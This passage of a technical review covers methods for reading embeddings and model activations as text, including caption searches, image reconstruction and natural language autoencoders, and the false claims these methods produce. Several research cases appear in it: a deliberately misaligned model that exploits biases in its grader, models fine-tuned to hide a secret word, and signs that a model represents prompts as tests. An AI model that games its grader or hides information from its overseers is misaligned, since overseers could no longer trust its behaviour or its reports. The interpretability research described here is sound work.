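| Nomic | 34.9 | 32.1 |

For comparison, captions that DeepSeek wrote from the correct tags for MSCOCO pictures scored 54.4. The method evidently works about equally well on all four encoders, and the scores fall only a little on less familiar pictures.

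The tags are less exact. The F1 for retrieving the right ones stayed below 0.25. When Chen and colleagues also counted a tag as found if the method retrieved one of its 50 nearest neighbours, F1 rose to as much as 0.8. That score compares the results with tags retrieved from the public encoder's own embedding of the picture, and F1 was substantially lower against tags from human captions. The 0.8 figure mostly shows that converting an embedding from one space to another preserves its general meaning.

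#### A hidden control

Chen and colleagues also fitted the matrix to a single picture. The resulting captions still scored above 20 on ROUGE-L, this time against captions generated from the correct tags. The researchers conclude that embeddings are vulnerable even when only one data point has leaked.

Their formula suggests a different interpretation. Let $v$ be the leaked embedding of the one known picture and $a$ its embedding in the public encoder's space. The fitted matrix then converts any other leaked embedding $u$ into

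$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,a$$

The fraction is a single number, so every converted embedding points in the direction of $a$, or in the opposite direction if the number is negative. Length doesn't affect retrieval, so nearly all pictures get the same ten tags. Captions with almost no information about the picture therefore score roughly what was measured here, slightly above 20. With 10,000 known pictures, the score approached 50, and the rise of nearly 30 points is a better measure of what the embeddings contributed than the score itself.

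#### The kitchen

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows a small kitchen and dining area with a wooden table, black chairs, metal shelves and track lighting. From its Gemini embedding, SLImE retrieved tags such as "open kitchen", "apartment kitchen" and "counter space", and one of DeepSeek's captions was "An apartment kitchen with an open floor plan". The description is quite good, and "apartment" and "open" are details one would not guess from "kitchen" alone. The captions omit the chairs, shelves and lighting.

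An image generator then made a rough picture from the converted embedding, and a multimodal model listed the objects in it with the help of the captions. Six of the nine objects, all common in kitchens, were also in the list for the original photo: a table, chairs, cabinets, a window, a sink and lighting. The less predictable objects, including the metal shelves, the toaster oven and the sofa, were missing, and the new list added a stove and a potted plant. So the example is good evidence that the embedding represents an open kitchen in an apartment, but weak evidence that it represents the individual objects.

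Across all the test pictures, F1 for the type of scene was about 0.75 to 0.88. F1 for relations between objects fell as low as 0 to 0.10 with some of the multimodal models. One can often infer the type of scene from any one of several objects, but a relation is correct only if both objects and their arrangement are correct.

### Turning embeddings into pictures

A picture can show some things that a short caption can't, such as the exact position of a chair. But it also has to fill in details that the embedding doesn't specify. A caption can mention "a student" without giving the student's gender, hair or clothes, while a picture has to show some of these.

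In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues used gradient search to find images that match a text in CLIP. Such a search tends to produce noise, so they changed the image slightly at random in every step and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Another CLIP model classified all 100 images for a prompt about a nurse as showing a woman, but only one of the images for a prompt about a firefighter. Neither prompt specified a gender. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which fits CLIP's weakness with word order.

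An image can also acquire content that isn't near the target. For the prompt "A beautiful landscape", the search produced images that a safety filter flagged as sexual. The words closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "nature", but those closest to the finished image's embedding included obscene words. Kazemi and colleagues warn that faults found this way may not appear when people use CLIP for its normal purposes.

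#### What the image prior adds

*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs real photos from their embeddings, using a diffusion model to keep the results realistic. The search adjusts the diffusion model's input, rather than the pixels, until the generated picture produces nearly the same features as the original. The paper compares the diffusion model with two weaker image priors on 100 ImageNet photos, using the output of CLIP's image encoder. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original photo, and 1 is a perfect match.

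| What the search adjusts | SSIM |
|---|---|
| pixels directly | 0.11 |
| input to the diffusion model's final decoder only | 0.33 |
| input to the whole diffusion model | 0.50 |

The encoder's output was the same in all three cases, so a poor reconstruction doesn't show that the output lacks information. A diffusion model can improve the reconstruction by helping the search use information already in the output, and also by adding typical details of its own.

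Another of their experiments shows how much a prior can add. They reconstructed photos from a deep layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. SSIM was 0.02 without a text prompt and 0.59 when they gave the diffusion model a short description of the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow". But the photos had simple backgrounds, so a plain picture of snow may already resemble many photos of snow. Scoring pictures generated from the prompt alone would show how much the features added. In a different case, the prompt "yellow pickup park along the road" didn't improve the reconstruction, apparently because the generated truck had the wrong shape and position.

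#### Searches that match the target but mean nothing

Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, tested what happens without a strong prior. In one experiment, he changed an image until BLIP, a captioning model, described it as "a red apple on a wooden table". When the image began as random noise, this took at most 100 steps, but the result still looked like noise. When it began as a photo of bananas on a table, BLIP eventually gave the same caption, but the image still showed no recognisable apple. Whisper, a speech recognition model, likewise transcribed the sentence from audio that sounded like noise.

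Park also searched for text vectors that would make the image generator Flux reproduce a given picture. The vocabulary words nearest to these vectors were unrelated words such as "purposes", "Protocol" and "father". Park concludes that these models' internal spaces lack the structure needed for meaningful inversion.

That conclusion is too broad. Five of the ten words nearest to the Flux vectors were the same at the random starting point and after 200 steps, so they reveal little about the picture. Park also tested models built for captioning, speech and generation, rather than encoders trained to place images near matching texts. Kazemi et al. and Zhang et al. obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP by restricting the search to natural-looking images. Park's experiments do show that an input can fully satisfy a model's objective without resembling anything a person would recognise.

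### What survives in pixels but not in text

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a network to reconstruct photos from the features of SigLIP, the encoder that MILS uses. They swapped red and blue in the reconstructed photos by multiplying the feature vector of each image patch by the same matrix, whatever the photo or the patch's position. SigLIP's features therefore encode colour in a simple, systematic way, even though a caption search may give a dog the wrong colour.

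However, their network received much more than MILS does. For a small photo, SigLIP produces a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in total. MILS compares captions with a single vector, the embedding. The encoder may lose colours and positions when it combines the grid into that vector, so these reconstructions can't establish what the embedding contains.

A model's training also affects the quality of reconstructions. SigLIP 2, which also learned to write captions and to predict hidden parts of images, gave significantly better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four image sizes tested. The extra tasks probably require details that contrastive training doesn't reward.

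Some properties are hard to recover as text even if the single vector contains them. A ten-word caption can't give the exact shade of the sand, the angle of the dog's legs and the position of every wave. Even one of these details is hard to recover, because captions rarely mention them. Adding a phrase like "slightly left of centre" therefore probably changes the similarity score less than a better word for "dog" would.

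Even a more accurate reconstruction doesn't identify one particular vector. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to features inside several networks, then reconstructed the input from the noisy features. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, reconstructions stayed close to the original photo even when the correlation between the noisy and original features was as low as 0.3. In CLIP, this was true only in the lower layers.

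Onoo and colleagues therefore define what a vector represents by what a chosen method recovers from it. By this definition, the same vector can represent a kitchen if the method is a caption search and a kitchen with black chairs if it is a classifier. They also require the method to be right for at least two inputs with different answers, which rules out a method that gives every picture the same description. Many different vectors can still lead to the same caption, especially a short one. If two photos both produce "Brown dog running on wet sand with a ball", their embeddings may contain different information about the dog's size, the weather and anything else the caption leaves out.

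## Interpretability methods that put representations into words

An embedding is the last of many vectors that an encoder computes. Interpretability researchers also want to describe the vectors inside a model, called activations, to learn what it represents while it processes an input. Some search over text much as MILS does, and others train a language model to write the descriptions.

### Describing the parts of CLIP

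CLIP's embedding of a picture is a sum, because each layer of the image encoder adds its output to a running total. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* splits this sum into the contributions of individual attention heads. Nearly all the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in the ViT-L model. Each head's contribution lies in the space that CLIP shares with text, so phrases can label it. The labelling algorithm, TEXTSPAN, works as follows:

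1. It collects one head's contributions for many pictures.
2. It computes the dot product of every phrase in a pool with every contribution.
3. It picks the phrase whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
4. It removes that phrase's direction from the contributions and from the other phrases, then returns to step 2.

Step 4 prevents the algorithm from picking ten ways to say the same thing. Using variation instead of average similarity removes any offset shared by all pictures, including the average gap between images and texts.

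The main experiments used 3,498 general image descriptions from ChatGPT, whereas MILS starts with class-based phrases. These descriptions preserved more of CLIP's classification accuracy than common English words or random directions did, for every number of phrases tested.

Some heads got phrases with an obvious theme. The top phrases for one were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and other heads seemed to specialise in colours, textures or places. A person still has to name the theme, and can read too much into the phrases. The head labelled "counting" got "Image with four people" but also "An image of the number 3", so it may respond to written numerals as well as to quantities. Many heads had no clear theme. The paper suggests that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack phrases that describe them, or that some may only make sense in combination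 with other heads.

The labels proved useful in a test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers often rely on the background, so they misclassify waterbirds on land. Replacing the outputs of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. The larger ViT-H improved less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

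### Searching for what excites a classifier

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe a whole class of an image classifier instead of a single vector. Their search needs only the classifier's output probabilities:

1. An image generator draws a picture from the current prompt.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class for that picture.
3. A program turns this probability and its recent trend into a short instruction, such as to keep going with small adjustments.
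4. One language model suggests edits to the prompt, and a second applies them.

The program also stores high-scoring prompts and tests their content words one at a time. The five best words become the description of the class. A search takes up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or four hours on two high-end GPUs.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured how well the five words matched the class name for 30 ImageNet classes. UNBOX scored 0.64 on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 0.49 on a vision transformer. CLIPDissect, which needs the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 on ResNet50 and 0.27 on the transformer. The paper calls the score both a similarity and an accuracy. It is probably the share of classes identified correctly from the words, because random words scored 0.03, or about 1 in 30.

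The more interesting results are the words that don't name the class. ResNet50's "snorkel" class responded to water, waves and marine animals, and the transformer's "space bar" class responded to almost any scene of someone typing. A text that scores well for the wrong reason is an error in a caption search, but it is what an auditor of a classifier wants to find. However, the image generator may add a snorkel to a picture of the sea even if the prompt doesn't mention one, so the class may be responding to the snorkel rather than the water. Carnemolla and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a poor match with the class name can reflect the classifier's bias, but a failed search would produce the same low score.

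On Waterbirds, a variant of the search found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds without needing any photos. When the researchers used these words to sort the training photos and retrained the classifier, accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% achieved with the true groups.

UNBOX did poorly when a class depended on features that are hard to name. In ImageNet, photos of howler monkeys often share a dense, leafy texture, and changes to the prompt hardly affected the probability of that class.

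### Natural language autoencoders

CLIP's heads can be labelled with phrases because a text encoder for the same space already exists, but a language model's activations have no such encoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), presents a method that trains a substitute. The method uses two models, each made from a copy of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone.

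Write $h$ for an activation, scaled to length 1, $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for a description. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\|h-R(z)\|^2\big]$$

If $R(z)$ also has length 1, minimising this error is the same as maximising the cosine similarity, as a caption search does. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

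$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation as a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and guesses what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

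Next, the verbalizer trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start version. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires a description to be true or even readable. They found that descriptions still became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of classification questions that a grader could answer from the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

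### Editing a description to change the output

To test whether descriptions capture something that the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta$, to the activation at the line break:

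$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

A vector made from a text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

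These tests support only the claims that the researchers edited. The descriptions of the couplet also referred to earlier text that didn't exist, such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

### False claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined such confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the input text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or details, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, one description for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

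Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Even so, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse trend when they repeated the training on three open models. Unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released:

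| Model under study | Picks the true continuation out of ten | Claims that are unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In the middle column, another language model had only the description. So a description can be very useful for prediction even when most of its claims are false. One input gave a singer's stage name and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description said the input gave someone's full name as "Kristopher Ellis". The name is wrong, but the description correctly indicates that a real name comes next.

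Lek and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contain more than the topic by comparing descriptions of closely related texts that have different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, a text's own description made the right answer about 1.8 to 3 times as probable as the other text's description did. After a few hundred training updates, the ratio was 3.3 to 11. Training therefore added specific information to the descriptions, but it also added false claims.

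Part of the problem may be that the loss ignores some correct information. The lowest possible error for a description depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the description scores no better than an empty one. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help to remove it. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B, while the descriptions remained about as useful overall.

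### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate another model's guesses. To test what happens when those guesses are bad, researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026 using Anthropic's code and changed only the guesses.

Reinforcement learning quickly removed nearly all the irrelevant content in two versions of the training. In one, every guess ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. This sentence disappeared from all descriptions within 100 of about 780 iterations, probably because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, and mentions of it fell to 0.6% within 200 iterations.

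False content does. In another version, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
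| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is plausible here if it is true of the input text. The two autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Even the normal version lost most of its plausible claims during training. By the end, 7.6% of its claims were plausible, which is close to Lek and colleagues' result for the released Qwen autoencoder, where 7.4% of claims had support.

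The researchers offer two hypotheses. The first is that a few true statements are enough for reconstruction. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude invents different falsehoods for different kinds of text, the reconstructor can learn to tell the kind of text from the falsehood. The evidence for the first hypothesis is more direct, but both could be true.

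The experiment used one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Larger models may do better. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen version's, so FVE is also a poor guide for comparing autoencoders for different models.

### Whether the description needs the activation

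A description can be true without revealing anything about the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) separates three possible sources of a correct answer: that model, the input text, and the verbalizer's own knowledge. The paper tests two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

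A standard test asks for facts such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline that receives the input text and the question but no activations. The scores are the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from that text. This did about as well as LIT for most kinds of fact. A verbalizer could therefore do well on the test by recovering the word "Japan" and supplying "yen" from its own knowledge.

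One experiment tested whether the verbalizer's answers came from the activations or from its own knowledge. It used a model trained on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. The verbalizer had never encountered these facts, so it could only get them from the activations. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer had been trained on the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have failed. LIT still gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute.

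The zero scores may overstate the problem, because a model that processes a person's name doesn't necessarily represent that person's favourite food in the layers tested. In a related version of the test, simple classifiers trained on the activations picked the right answer from up to ten options in only 18% to 38% of cases. The reverse test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on where the information is stored.

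Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, which came later. In these, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two have nearly the same knowledge. This makes such errors less common but harder to detect.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word and verbalized the difference between each model's activations and those of the original. This recovered the word for most of the models. An autoencoder trained for the original model has no information from training about which word a fine-tuned model conceals, so that information must have come from the activations.

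### Frozen scorers and trained reconstructors

MILS and natural language autoencoders both score a text by how well it matches a vector, but MILS uses a frozen scorer, while the autoencoder trains its reconstructor together with the verbalizer. This difference determines which kinds of false text can score well.

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "horse" whenever the activation represented a dog and "cow" whenever it represented a cat. A reconstructor that trains alongside it can learn to translate "horse" into the dog activation and "cow" into the cat activation. The loss would be as low as with true descriptions. More generally, let $\pi$ be any rule that swaps texts one for one, and $\pi^{-1}$ the rule that swaps them back. Then

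$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h))$$

so a verbalizer that applies $\pi$ and a reconstructor that undoes it achieve exactly the same loss as the original pair. Only the starting point of training and the penalty for moving away from it favour the ordinary meaning of words.

The swap fails with a frozen scorer because SigLIP's text encoder gives "horse" the same embedding however often the generator uses it, and that embedding is a poor match for a photo of a dog. The generator and scorer can't develop a private code because neither one is trained. But a frozen scorer also keeps its faults, and a search can exploit them, as ZSinvert's did when it selected texts with fewer of the right words. Freezing the reconstructor during reinforcement learning would therefore probably replace private codes with exploits. Researchers can at least study a frozen scorer's faults once and expect them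 in every search, while each jointly trained pair may develop its own code.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in small models trained on template stories, where every fact is known. The test changes one claim at a time. If the reconstruction gets worse, it depends on that claim. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false claims. When Dingeto used a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

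The same test gave a different result on the released Qwen autoencoder, whose reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control where a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28% of the time. The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to rely on the overall meaning. That fits the hypothesis that a few true statements are enough.

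Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words. These tests can't rule out a code made of false facts, because a false name is still there after translation. A separately trained reconstructor is the better test for a code of that kind.

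Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can show that a text identifies an activation without showing that the text describes it correctly. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev reported that the descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but didn't take this as evidence that they were good. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a false statement can provide as well as a true one.

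### Which controls carry over

Most of the controls for caption searches have a counterpart for verbalizers, and researchers have already used several of them:

| Control for a caption search | Counterpart for a verbalizer | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| search with a different embedding | description of a closely related text | Lek and colleagues |
| guess without the embedding | answer from the input text alone | Li and colleagues |
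| change one detail of the caption | change or delete one claim and reconstruct again | Dingeto; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| score with another encoder | use a separately trained reconstructor | Dingeto |
| edit one detail of the picture | edit one property of the prompt | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

Scoring the true description is harder for an activation than for a photo, because nobody can look at an activation and write down what the model represents the way a person can caption a photo. Researchers can check claims about the input text, and they can train models with known secrets, but for most claims about a model's reasoning they have no correct text to compare with.

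Editing the prompt offers a partial check on the descriptions. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's representations sometimes indicated that the model represented a task as a test, even when its answer didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had test prompts rewritten to look more like ordinary requests. Such descriptions then became less common or stayed equally common in all 11 sets of tests, though several differences were within the noise. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. This suggests that the descriptions respond to something real. But as the researchers acknowledge, flagging 20% of tasks doesn't mean that the model represents 20% of them as tests.

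### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

A tool that is often wrong can still help researchers decide what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The evidence for this explanation is the training data itself, which the descriptions only helped the researchers to find.

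An open-ended description gives better evidence here than an answer to a question, because the question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks a verbalizer whether the user is Russian, a plausible "yes" would be weak evidence. The evidence is better if the verbalizer repeatedly mentions Russian without being asked, especially if it rarely does so for other inputs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. Agents with an autoencoder could find this cause without access to the training data, which agents with the other tools didn't do reliably. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights instead of reading it from each activation. Either source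 is useful for this audit, because the weights originally came from the model under investigation, but only the activation can support a claim about what the model represented at a particular moment.

The approach works best when a hypothesis is easy to check. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions also contain so many false details that following up every claim makes little sense. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and testing those by another method, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or tracing which internal features affected the answer.
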